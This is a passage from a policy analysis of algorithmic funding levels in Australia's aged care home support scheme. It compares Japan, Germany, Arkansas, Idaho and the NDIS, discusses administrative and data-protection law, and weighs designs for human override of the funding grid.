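Reviewing every case takes a lot of experts' time, so researchers in the 2017 study looked for cases that didn't need full review. In one simulation, they kept it for people who couldn't swallow, people whose computed grade differed from their previous one, and people in care grades 1 to 4 who were within five minutes of the next grade up. About 47% of renewals would have skipped full review. Boards had raised only 1.3% of the results in those cases and lowered 0.4%.

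Since April 2018, municipalities have been able to use a shorter review when a renewal meets six conditions. The main ones are that the computer's grade matches the previous one and that the person is not within three minutes of a higher grade. In the second half of the 2022 financial year, 370,581 renewals qualified, and municipalities used the shorter review for 195,241 of them. In all six municipalities the ministry interviewed, boards approved these cases in batches.

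The ministry has been reluctant to remove the boards altogether. In December 2022 its advisory council urged caution about a proposal to stop even notifying boards of these cases. The council feared that decisions would be less fair and less medically sound if impartial experts didn't discuss them.

A system with expert review can be at least as fast as Australia's. In the same half-year, applicants in Japan waited an average of 40 days from application to decision, including the board's review. In October 2025, Australians outside hospital were waiting almost two weeks longer just for an assessment.

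### Germany's exception for special needs

Germany's long-term care insurance appears to let its assessors override the funding formula. An assessor scores how independent a person is in six areas of life, such as mobility and self-care, and a formula weights and adds the scores to give a total out of 100. The total determines which of five care grades the person gets, and grade 5 requires at least 90 points. But section 15(4) of Social Code Book XI, the law on care insurance, says that people with a "special constellation of needs" can get grade 5 with fewer points.

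The exception exists because a person can reach 90 points only with both physical and cognitive impairments, as the Bundessozialgericht (2024), Germany's highest court for social security cases, explained. Someone with a severe but purely physical condition would always fall short, however much help they needed.

The man who brought the case was born in 1962 with shortened arms and legs, and could neither grip nor walk in the usual sense. His insurer put him on grade 2, then moved him to grade 3 after he objected. He argued that his situation was at least comparable to the special cases in the law and that he should have grade 5.

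The court ruled against him, holding that section 15(4) lets the authorities add rules for very rare situations but doesn't let officials decide individual hardship cases. The national guidelines list only one special constellation, which covers a person who can't use either arm or either leg and has completely lost the ability to grip, stand and walk. An expert had found that the man could do some everyday tasks wholly or partly by himself, using aids and techniques he had developed over his life. The court said that the guidelines bind insurers and assessors, partly to prevent unequal treatment. It also found the guidelines lawful, which meant that judges couldn't add a comparable constellation of their own.

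Germany therefore has a narrow exception that everyone must apply in the same way, much like the five priority points that Australia now gives to everyone with motor neurone disease. Officials based the list partly on past discretionary decisions, as Japan did with dementia. An expert panel examined hardship assessments under the old law and in 2013 recommended two constellations, but a later practical study supported only the first. The second was for people with severe behavioural disturbances who were a danger to themselves or others. The man's case also shows that a listed exception has its own boundary, and a person just outside it is in the same position as someone just below a cut-off in the formula.

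People can still object to their scores. The Medizinischer Dienst Bund's *Bericht über die Tätigkeit und Personalausstattung der Medizinischen Dienste 2024–2025* (2026), a report from the national body for the assessment services, records 282,751 assessments after an objection in 2025, or 8.7% of the total. In Australia, the roughly 800 requests for review by late March 2026 were probably about 1% of assessments. The Australian system was five months old and many people may not have known that they could request a review, so the gap is weak evidence of which country's formula is more accurate.

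In Germany, assessors recommended a higher grade for 69% of the people who applied for one in 2025, according to the Medizinischer Dienst Bund's *Report Pflegebedürftigkeit 2026* (2026). Those people were mostly reporting that their needs had grown since their last assessment, so the figure is not the success rate of objections or the share of earlier grades that were wrong.

### Arkansas cuts home care hours

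For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help at home a disabled person could get under Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They commonly awarded up to 56 hours a week, according to a case summary by Midpage (2017). In January 2016 the state merged two home care programmes into one, ARChoices, and began using a formula that sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours that nurses could no longer adjust.

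The Arkansas Department of Human Services says the federal Medicaid agency approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. About 8,800 people were in the programme, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

Seven people sued. Justia's summary of the appeal ruling, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, records their claim that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, which would take a person from 56 hours a week to about 32. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented them, says in *ARChoices* that about 100 people came to it for help within a year, and that the state had cut most of these people's hours by 20–60%.

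People with the most severe disabilities seemed to have lost the most under the formula, but people who had gained hours had no reason to call a lawyer, and the department had not published figures on who had gained or lost.

The formula ran to 16 pages. According to Legal Aid, senior officials testified that they didn't understand it. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that the lawsuits had also exposed mistakes in the software. It handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which affected hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours, and it left out problems related to diabetes. A nurse might have seen that a person's hours were too low, but somebody had to examine the code to find out why. This is a good argument for letting outsiders reproduce the Australian algorithm's results, even if a human can override them.

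### What the Arkansas courts decided

In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from cutting the plaintiffs' hours. It agreed that they faced irreparable harm and would probably win. The plaintiffs argued that the state had not given proper public notice because its announcement of the new rules didn't mention the formula. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports that one plaintiff, Bradley Ledgerwood, had already persuaded a hearing officer to reverse the cut to his hours. That decision didn't help anyone else.

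In May 2018 a county judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that the department had not given proper notice and barred it from using the formula until it had adopted a valid rule. The federal Medicaid agency refused to let the department return to relying on nurses' judgement, so for a time it could use neither method. In an email that the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette quoted, an official wrote that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion".

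The department responded with an emergency rule that brought the formula back. Griffen found the department in contempt of court, Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. The state's Supreme Court overturned that finding in 2019. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the chief justice dissented, objecting that the department hadn't shown it had even asked the federal agency about another method.

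State legislators let the permanent rules through after hearing from disabled people who had lost hours. But the committee's chairman said this was "not the system we want", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. In 2019 Arkansas replaced the formula with a new assessment and a list of standard times for particular tasks, which nurses use to work out a person's hours.

The courts did not decide whether the formula measured need correctly. A government that loses a case about notice can publish the same formula with proper notice and keep using it, as Arkansas tried to do. Australia put its funding grid in the Rules before the programme began, so the closest Australian parallel to the notice problem is the missing method for compounding factors.

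### Idaho and unreliable data

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho challenged the formula that set their yearly Medicaid budgets, after many of the budgets had fallen sharply. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. In March 2016, federal judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated the constitutional right to due process, which requires the government to use fair procedures before it takes away a benefit.

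Much of the problem was poor data. Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records because of errors and gaps, and had based the formula on the rest. In a settlement the court approved in 2017, Idaho agreed to develop a new way of setting budgets.

Australia checked more than that, since Taylor Fry reviewed its trial data, but sound data can still produce a poor formula. An override would also have been a weak remedy in Idaho, because when a formula is unreliable for thousands of people, officials have to correct so many budgets that they are in effect deciding them all again.

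### Australia's disability scheme

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for more than 770,000 disabled Australians, is moving towards setting budgets by formula, as in aged care. Planners have traditionally decided which supports are "reasonable and necessary" for each person. Parliament changed the law in 2024 so that an assessor can instead measure a person's support needs and a set method can turn the result into a budget. The agency that runs the scheme planned to start using this approach in mid-2026.

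The planned limits on human judgement are at least as strict as those in Support at Home. *Guardian Australia* reported in December 2025 that staff would have no discretion to amend the computer-generated plans. The Administrative Review Tribunal would be able to order another assessment, but not to change the plan. In aged care, but not under these plans, the tribunal can correct Joan's scores and give her the corresponding level.

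The government introduced a further bill on 14 May 2026. The World Socialist Web Site, which strongly opposes the bill, says in *Australia* (2026) that it would cut $38 billion from the scheme. The bill would also test what a person can do without help, equipment or home modifications, and leave out their environment and personal circumstances as far as possible. A Senate committee recommended in June that Parliament pass the bill, and the committee's final report was due on 14 August.

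That test would treat family help differently from the aged care algorithm. Under Support at Home, a wife's care can raise her husband's needs met score and reduce his funding. Measuring what he can do alone would avoid that problem, but if the measure also left out his home, it would treat a man with stairs and no lift like one who lives on the ground floor. In *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, Davy sees the NDIS reforms as a closer parallel to aged care than Robodebt is, because the reforms and the aged care system both turn needs into scores and use weights that the government had not published when she wrote.

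### The systems compared

| System and formula | Who may change the result | Permitted grounds | How often | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support at Home: scores and a grid give one of eight levels | Nobody, for ongoing levels; an escalation pathway is due in January 2027 | None until then | Never | Same answers, same level; error rate unknown |
| Japan: 74 answers become minutes of care and a grade | A local board of experts | The person needs more or less care than the computer estimated | 14.8% of renewals in early 2016 (11.7% up, 3.1% down) | Mostly returns people to their previous grade; past changes helped to improve the formula for dementia |
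| Germany: weighted points give one of five grades | Nobody case by case; assessors apply one listed exception | Loss of use of both arms and both legs | Meant for very rare cases | Uniform, but excludes people just outside the definition |
| Arkansas, 2016–18: groups with fixed weekly hours | Not nurses; a hearing officer reversed at least one cut | No professional discretion | No overall figure | Plaintiffs reported average cuts of 43%; the state replaced the formula |
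| Idaho: a formula sets yearly budgets | A court struck down the formula as a whole | Arbitrary results | One ruling, covering everyone affected | The state agreed to develop a new method |
| NDIS, as planned: a needs assessment generates a budget | Not staff; the tribunal could order a new assessment | A faulty assessment | No results yet | Unknown |

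## What the law says about human decisions

Courts in Arkansas and Idaho ruled against formulas that officials had adopted without proper notice or built on bad data. Joan would have a harder case in Australia, because Parliament authorised a formula for her funding level and the government put most of it in the Rules. Australian law has long protected people from officials who refuse to use their discretion, but it gives much less protection when the official had none.

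### Policies and the duty to listen

In the 1960s the British Board of Trade could give companies grants for new equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for items costing less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost just under £20 each, and the Board refused it a grant for them. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid accepted that an agency with many similar applications could adopt a policy so precise that people might call it a rule, as long as the agency would still listen to anyone with something new to say.

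Australian legislation contains a similar principle. Under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, a court can set aside a decision if an official exercised a discretionary power by following a policy "without regard to the merits of the particular case".

The best-known Australian statement of how policy and discretion fit together comes from a deportation case. Drake, an American living in Australia, faced deportation after a drug conviction. A tribunal upheld the order, but the Federal Court sent the case back because the tribunal had not made clear whether it had reached its own view or simply applied the minister's policy. In *Re Drake and Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs (No 2)* (1979), the tribunal's president, Gerard Brennan, wrote that the tribunal should normally apply a lawful ministerial policy unless there were strong reasons against it, such as an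 injustice in the particular case. He reasoned that inconsistency makes decisions look arbitrary.

This is close to what Schauer calls giving a rule presumptive force. If the funding grid were only a departmental policy, Joan could rely on *Drake* to argue that someone had to consider whether it treated her unjustly. The department could rely on the same case to argue that she needed a strong reason for an exception, since Frank and everyone else with her scores got level 3.

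### When the law prescribes the method

But the grid is law, so the argument from *Drake* mostly doesn't apply. The 1 November 2025 version of the Aged Care Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) requires the department to set a person's level "in accordance with any criteria, methods or procedures prescribed by the rules". A delegate must therefore keep to the grid, and would break that section by giving Joan level 4 out of sympathy. The ban on applying a policy rigidly doesn't help her, because it covers only discretionary powers.

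The Rules also determine which facts count. As first published on the Federal Register of Legislation, they define the IAT as the questionnaire that existed on the day the Rules commenced. The functional independence score is the total for the questions about function and a modified mobility test, excluding the question on upper body strength. The needs met score is the total for the questions that ask "Is the need being met?" A reviewer who thinks the tool should have included a question about whether Joan is about to lose her home can't add one.

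These definitions restrict the department too. If it changed the scored questions in its software without changing the Rules, the resulting levels might have no legal basis.

Joan may be able to argue that the law does not settle when compounding factors are "significant", and that the department's equations are only a policy on what the word means. The Act allows the Rules to name a scientific population study, from which the department would derive its method for deciding when these factors are significant. The Rules name one for nursing homes but not for home support, and they also leave out the equations. If a tribunal agreed with her, it could decide for itself whether her factors were significant, and she could move from level 3 to level 4. The department could reply that the word takes its meaning from the tool. Nobody seems to have tested the point, and the answer would depend partly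 on how the tribunal read section 81-7, which defines the factors.

Parliament has since amended the Act. The Federal Register of Legislation lists a later version of the *Aged Care Act 2024* (2024), dated 31 October 2026. But five days before that date, EconoTimes reports, the Ombudsman said the law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions.

### Whether a computer's output is a decision

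Australian courts have sometimes doubted that an automated output is a legal decision. If Joan's funding level were not a legal decision, she would have nothing to challenge.

The leading case is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), which considered whether a computer-generated letter amounted to a decision to let a taxpayer off part of his debt. According to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required ATO speaks on correspondence error*, Pintarich owed about $822,000 in tax and roughly $344,000 in interest. An officer at the tax office sent him the letter, which agreed to accept a lump sum of about $839,000 and said this included the estimated interest. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he owed more.

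Two of the three judges held that no decision had been made about the interest, because a decision required a mental process of reaching a conclusion and nobody had gone through one. The officer had used a bulk template and could not change its wording or its interest calculation. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented, warning that automated systems were challenging the assumption that a decision begins in somebody's mind. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little chance of success.

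Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, thought the case raised doubts about whether traditional doctrines still suit automated government. The article *Deliberation and automation* uses the case to argue for a more flexible, modern reading of "decision" in the judicial review legislation.

Section 582 of the Aged Care Act 2024 allows the "System Governor", in practice the department, to use computer programs for certain decisions, and treats the program's action "for all purposes" as the department's own. A person can therefore challenge their funding level even if no human considered it.

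It is not entirely clear whether anyone is supposed to decide a person's level of ongoing home support. An internal email of October 2025, in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), says that assessment delegates would make these decisions in practice. But the department's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025), a notice required by the Act, lists levels for ongoing home support as automated and says that delegates make the "other" level decisions. On that account, the delegate who approves Joan's access to home support does not decide her level, even as a formality.

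### Correct decisions and preferable ones

In the first *Drake* case, the Federal Court said that a tribunal should ask whether a decision was "the correct or preferable one". Lawyers usually take "correct" to apply where the law allows only one answer, and "preferable" where it allows several. The grid allows one level for any set of scores, so a tribunal reviewing Joan's level can ask only whether it is correct.

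The same limit applies at the earlier stage of internal reconsideration. The reviewer must be either the original decision-maker or someone at least as senior who had no part in the decision, and must act fairly and consider the assessment report. The reviewer can confirm, vary or replace Joan's level, but must also follow the grid, because the Act treats the new decision as if the reviewer had made it under section 78. If the department doesn't notify her of a result within 90 days, the Act treats the original level as confirmed, and she can go to the tribunal.

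*Reviewing decisions*, a guide from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, gives an invented example of a successful review. Margaret is 78, lives alone and has a mild cognitive impairment. She is in the medium priority category, but has recently had several falls and is struggling with daily tasks. She sends in new medical records and a letter from her doctor, and the reviewer moves her to high priority.

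This also fits the points system exactly, although the guide's wording suggests a judgement about how much Margaret is suffering. She gets two points for living alone and having a cognitive impairment, which makes her medium priority. If the doctor's letter convinces the reviewer that she needs home support urgently, she gets two more points and becomes high priority. Review helps her because the points system already counts urgent need.

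Home care applicants also get less from reconsideration than nursing home residents do. When a resident asks for a review of their funding level, the department must arrange a new assessment, and the reviewer must take it into account. The Act doesn't require this for home support. Joan's reviewer can ask her for more information, but could also decide from the original assessor's report. If the assessor misjudged her, the reviewer would be less likely to discover it that way.

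She may also have little idea what to argue, because the Act doesn't require the department to give reasons for her funding level. The notice must state the level, when it takes effect and how to request a reconsideration. The department must give reasons when it approves her access to home support, but for the funding level the Act guarantees them only after she has requested a reconsideration and received a decision.

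No tribunal decision on a Support at Home level appears to have been published yet. The first would be important if it dealt with the compounding factors. An ordinary dispute about whether a neighbour's help meets Joan's needs would be decided on its facts, so the decision would give little guidance on anyone else's level.

### The department's power to replace a computer's result

*Automating administrative processes* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing), another part of the official guide, says that the System Governor or a delegate "can always override" an incorrect automated action. A reader could easily conclude from this that Support at Home already has a human override.

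Section 582(4) lets the department replace a computer's action if satisfied that it "is not correct", but this power is probably much narrower than the one critics want. Suppose a software fault puts Joan on level 2 when her scores give her level 3. The department can put her on level 3 and backdate the change. But if the software applied the grid properly and put her on level 3, that result is legally correct, even if every clinician who meets her thinks it is too low. A replacement decision would also be made under section 78 and would have to follow the Rules.

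The department might try to read "not correct" more broadly, to include a level that is clinically wrong. That would be risky unless the Rules were changed, because any level above 3 would still conflict with the grid.

The department must state in its annual report how many results it replaced in this way and what kinds of computer action were wrong. Those figures would help show how reliable the software is, but they would leave out people who fare badly under the grid itself.

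### A discretion that the software left out

If Parliament created a real discretion, the department would have to rebuild its systems to allow for it. Australia's employment department failed to do this with the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system of penalties for unemployed people who don't meet the conditions of their payments.

Until April 2022, the law required officials to cancel some people's payments. An amendment then gave officials a choice, so they had to consider each person's circumstances before cancelling, but the computer system kept operating as before. Under the amended law, 964 people lost their payments before the government stopped the cancellations in July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and published a report, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*.

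According to Austaxpolicy's summary of the report, the cancellations were not lawful and the agencies' own quality checks had missed the problem. While drafting the amendment, the employment department had not consulted enough with the staff who ran the system or with Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. After officials identified the unlawful cancellations, there was a significant delay before they paused them all. The Ombudsman published a second report on 9 December 2025. In *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted the recommendations that applied to it.

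In that case, officials cancelled payments without using a discretion the law had given them. The aged care law gives delegates no discretion over the level, so the case doesn't show that the aged care algorithm is unlawful. It would become relevant if delegates were given a power to depart from the grid. They could not then lawfully treat every result as final, and their decisions could be unlawful if the software offered no way to use the power or a manager told staff never to use it.

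### Robodebt and the missing federal framework

Under Robodebt, the government calculated debts for people on benefits by spreading their yearly income evenly across fortnights, and often demanded money they didn't owe. The law did not allow officials to prove a debt that way. The aged care algorithm, which critics often compare to Robodebt, differs on this point because the Rules prescribe the funding grid.

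The royal commission into Robodebt reported in July 2023 and made two recommendations on automated decisions. The first was that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Under this framework, people would have a clear route to review, departments would explain automated processes in plain language, and independent experts could examine business rules and algorithms. The second was that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions.

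Neither recommendation requires a human to be able to override a result. They would help Joan's family find out how the algorithm reached level 3, and an auditor could check whether it treats people with dementia badly. The Ombudsman found that the health department has not complied with the recommendations. This is a little harsh on the second one, because one department can't set up an auditor for the whole government.

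In November 2023 the government accepted all of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. A year later the Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper on the framework, but Parliament does not appear to have passed a general law since. From 10 December 2026, a smaller reform to the Privacy Act will require privacy policies to disclose the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make and the personal information those programs use. The reform won't require agencies to publish a formula, nor will it allow anyone to depart from one.

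### European rights against automated decisions

European law covers human involvement in much more detail. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The processing doesn't have to involve AI, so a fixed formula can count.

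An official's signature may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, a delegate's approval would not make Joan's level a human decision if the delegate had to accept the algorithm's result. A government could still argue that the process as a whole was not solely automated, because the assessor uses judgement in answering the questions. The SCHUFA case didn't involve anyone in that role.

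Even if Article 22 applied, it would not necessarily give Joan an override. It allows a country to authorise automated decisions by law, as long as that law protects people's rights and interests, with extra conditions for health data. The GDPR expressly guarantees human intervention for decisions based on a contract or consent, but it leaves the safeguards for decisions authorised by law largely to the authorising law.

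Germany has a safeguard of this kind for social benefits. Section 31a of Social Code Book X allows a fully automated decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The agency must also take into account relevant facts that the person provides and the automated procedure would have missed. This duty comes closer to what Joan needs than a general right to speak to a human. But a fact is relevant only if it counts under the benefit rules, as the man with shortened limbs found when he asked for care grade 5.

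### Why the AI Act might not apply

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit requirement that people be able to override an algorithm. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a "high-risk" AI system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. High-risk uses include deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that year the EU agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses of this kind.

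The EU AI Act's rules would probably not cover the Australian algorithm. The Act defines AI by a system's ability to infer how to produce its outputs, and its introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The funding grid plainly falls within that exclusion. The compounding factors are less clear because their fixed weights came from data, though European Commission guidance excludes some basic statistical methods from the definition.

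A government might have to allow overrides if it replaced the grid with a machine-learning model, but could go on forbidding them if it kept the grid, even if both put Joan on level 3. That is odd from her point of view. The difference makes some sense if outsiders can read and challenge the grid's rules, but less if the government has only partly published them.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. The new provisions, in force since February 2026, generally allow significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

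Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive information, including health data, which an aged care assessment would almost certainly use. A British version of Support at Home would normally need either the person's explicit consent or both legal authority and a substantial public interest.

The British Act does not specify what the human can do after intervening. An official could read Joan's file, listen to her daughter and agree that Joan needs more help. But if her scores meant level 3 under a statute, the official would need power from the benefit legislation to award level 4, because data protection law would not by itself provide it.

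### What Joan could gain from a legal challenge

With a good lawyer, Joan could make the department explain its reasoning, correct a wrong answer or fix a software fault. A new statutory discretion would let her insist that somebody seriously consider an exception. The tribunal could consider one too, unless Parliament said otherwise.

She could also challenge the grid itself by asking a court to rule that the Rules went beyond what the Act allows, or were so unreasonable that Parliament could not have meant to authorise them. Courts seldom accept the second argument, and would be unlikely to accept it just because the cut-offs seem harsh. If she won, the court would not draw up a replacement, and the government could issue a new grid that kept level 3 at the same amount and moved the boundaries only slightly.

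None of these claims would settle whether $22,000 a year is enough for Joan to live safely at home. A judge can compare her level with the grid, but the law has no separate measure of her needs that could show whether the grid is right.

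## Partial overrides and what they would cost

If Joan's scores are right and level 3 is still too little for her, a tribunal can't help. Parliament could, and it has options between the present ban and letting assessors set any level they like. The table compares five of these options, with full discretion in the last row. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Design | Who decides | Grounds | Speed | Errors it can fix | How people could abuse it |
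|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing answers after the assessment | The assessor, when a delegate returns the file | An answer is wrong or missing | Days | Wrong inputs | Changing a true answer to reach a higher level |
| Exception for listed conditions | The government writes the list; the assessor checks the diagnosis | The condition is on the list | Immediate once listed, but listing can take months | Known gaps that affect a whole group | Well-organised groups lobby their way on first |
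| Referral to a central panel | Experts who have not met the person | The level clearly doesn't fit the person's needs | Weeks | Unusual cases, however large the error | Officials refuse cases to save money; providers refer clients in bulk |
| Assessor's override limited to one level | The assessor | Professional judgement | Immediate | Errors of one level, and part of larger ones | Assessors add a level as a matter of routine |
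| Override with written reasons and a second signature | The assessor and a senior colleague | A stated fact that the scored questions omit | Days | Unusual cases | Stock reasons and automatic signatures |
| Full discretion | The assessor or delegate | The merits of the case | Immediate | Any error | Funding depends on who assesses a person and who speaks up for them |

Overrides limited to one level can still do a lot of good. Suppose Joan should be on level 5 and the algorithm puts her on level 3. Raising her to level 4 cuts her squared error from 4 to 1, a reduction of three-quarters. If level 3 was right, the same change adds an error of only 1. But the limit works badly where a small change in score moves someone several levels. If the questions missed something that should have lowered Joan's functional independence by one point, she belongs on level 6, and raising her to level 4 would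 still leave her about $18,400 a year short.

A panel could correct an error of any size, but it might struggle with the number of cases. If assessors referred 5% of 200,000 assessments a year, the panel would receive 10,000 cases, or about 40 every working day. At half an hour each, these would require about three full-time panels. Panel members would also work from a file, as did most of the bail judges who performed worse than a points system.

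The effect of requiring a second signature on an override depends on what the person signing worries about. Child protection workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to reject some scores, but still rejected many that a software fault had produced. In American immigration detention, supervisors increasingly reversed decisions to release people. Before looking at the proposed level, a senior colleague in aged care could confirm that the fact given as the reason for the override is true and that the scored questions left it out. Otherwise she might mainly consider whether the increase looked expensive.

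### Correcting answers and adding a condition

Australia's editing function is a form of input correction. Before 29 June 2026, assessors couldn't reopen a finalised IAT, even to correct a mistake, according to The Medical Republic. The older person had to request a formal review, which could take up to 90 days (HelloCare, *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains*, 2026). A delegate can now send the assessment back and see both the original result and the new one, but the department allows this only once per assessment (Egan, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, 2026).

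HelloCare reports that if the results differ, the assessor's manager decides which is more appropriate. Under the grid, this choice gives the manager no discretion over funding. If Joan's neighbour has moved away, the answers that include the neighbour's help are wrong, and the manager can't choose the old level just because it seems more sensible.

Figures on formal reviews suggest that correcting facts could help a fair number of people. Liao reports that by early June people had made 989 requests for review since the IAT became mandatory, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. The department had finalised 606 of them. It upheld 92 decisions and changed 132, or 59% of those two groups combined. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers must follow the same rules, so most of the changes probably came from different findings about the person. But the figures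 don't separate decisions about funding levels from other decisions, and people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review and see it through.

An assessor could misuse the editing function by lowering Joan's needs met score from 28 to 27 when her help had not changed. The department could look for this by comparing scores before and after editing. If an unusual number of returned assessments ended up just past a cut-off, some assessors would probably be editing scores to reach a level.

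The Medical Republic reports that Kathy Eagar, who led the design of the nursing home classification, called the function a "potential workaround" that adds inefficiencies and saves the department from admitting a problem. She is right that the function can't help anyone whose answers are accurate, but it is still a better way to fix a wrong answer than a 90-day review.

The rule that puts everyone with motor neurone disease in the urgent category is an exception for a listed condition. According to Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026), as of 30 June everyone in the urgent category received funding within a month, while medium priority applicants waited five to six months. But the rule doesn't change a person's funding level, so someone with motor neurone disease whose level is too low gets funding sooner but still doesn't get enough.

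Liao reports that Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, called the announcement a confession, not a reform. It could be both, because the government admitted that the priority rule had failed these people and then corrected it for all of them at once.

### The Senate's override bill

A bill titled "Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments" would have gone much further. Ruston sponsored it with the Greens and David Pocock, and it passed the Senate on 2 July 2026, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026) lists three changes. Qualified assessors could overturn a result if they believed the IAT had underestimated a person's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to be more transparent, including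 about how the tool was used. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could seek a reassessment.

Egan quotes documents supporting the bill, which say that the IAT would work "in a supporting capacity only" and that assessors could record an outcome based on their professional judgement. That would give assessors close to full discretion. If they could use the power only when needs had been under-identified, however, they could raise Joan from level 3 to level 5 but couldn't lower someone whose level was too high. The bill would then protect people from cuts and push costs up.

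The bill's legal effect would also depend on the delegate, who decides the level under section 78 of the Aged Care Act. Egan describes amendments to subsections 62(1A) and 76(1A). An assessor's change to the outcome would raise Joan's funding only if the final law also let the delegate depart from the grid.

Only Labor voted against the bill in the Senate. But Brown pointed out that day, in *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*, that Labor had the numbers to block it in the House of Representatives. Aged Care Insite reports that the government later moved to shut down debate on the bill in the House.

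### The escalation pathway

On the morning of the Senate vote, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised a narrower power. According to Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026), a delegate would send a case to the System Governor, the department's secretary, who could use discretion to change the result. Rae expected this to help only a few people, those whose needs the tool "doesn't neatly capture". The pathway is due to open in January 2027.

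The escalation pathway most resembles referral to a central panel, but a department head would decide cases instead of independent experts. Other officials would probably handle most of them. A small team could apply the grounds consistently, but the department also manages the home care budget, so it has a reason to refuse requests. Japan reduces that conflict of interest by normally keeping municipal employees off its boards.

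Who can start an escalation will matter as much as who decides it. Egan describes delegates escalating cases. According to Aged Care Insite, Craig Gear, chief executive of the Older Persons Advocacy Network, welcomed the chance for older people and their advocates to have a decision escalated. If escalation depends on someone asking for it, Joan's daughter will ask but Frank won't. If delegates must check every file for signs of a poor fit, Frank's case could still be escalated, provided his assessor wrote down what she saw.

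An "exceptional circumstances" test could also exclude some of the people with the strongest complaints. Suppose the grid puts 5,000 people with dementia two levels too low. An official could refuse each of them because their circumstances are common. The pathway suits the woman who is losing both her sight and her home, but not a mistake that affects thousands, unless the department changes the rule once it has seen enough such cases.

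### Why the government prefers a narrow power

The Labor senator Anita Green argued that "unfettered discretion" to override levels or priority would risk undermining fairness and slowing access, Aged Care Insite reports. Reassessments could slow access even if no one got a higher level, because the bill would have let people assessed since November 2025 request them. At 200,000 assessments a year, that would be about 133,000 people by the start of July. If a tenth of them asked for a reassessment, assessors would have more than three weeks of extra work, and new applicants would wait longer.

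Rae's other defence of the system is weaker. In a June interview that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing published, he answered a question about the lack of human intervention by describing the old system, in which some people waited ten months just for an assessment. An override comes after the assessment, so allowing overrides wouldn't bring back those delays unless they took up a lot of assessors' time.

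Sector leaders objected that professional judgement must be available in every assessment, not only for outliers. Ageing Australia, the providers' association, said it had given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. These could be useful test cases, but they can't show that the problem is widespread. Ruston wanted the override power written into primary legislation, and complained that the government's alternative "might materialise in a few months' time". Gear wanted to know how people could appeal and what would happen as their circumstances changed.

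Even after the government announced its alternative, the critics had support from the Ombudsman, who recommended a wider power for delegates, EconoTimes reports, and from the Senate committee, which recommended one for clinicians, according to Cedar News. Giving the power to delegates would need some care, because non-clinical delegates can approve only entry-level support, equipment and home modifications, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026). Only a clinical delegate could award level 1 to a person wrongly placed in the entry-level scheme.

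The independent review, due in the first half of 2027, could recommend moving the cut-offs or changing how compounding factors count. The review isn't an override, but either change would help everyone affected by the same fault. Egan reports that the three-month review of the priority rules that health minister Mark Butler announced in June 2026 didn't cover human oversight.

### The price of one extra level

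The cost of overrides depends on how many there are and how far they move people:

yearly cost = assessments × share that produce an ongoing level × share raised × value of the increase

A simple estimate is based on 200,000 assessments a year, all assumed to result in an ongoing level, with each increase costing $7,730, the gap between levels 3 and 4 at the 2025 rates. The last column shows how many level 4 budgets the same money would pay for.

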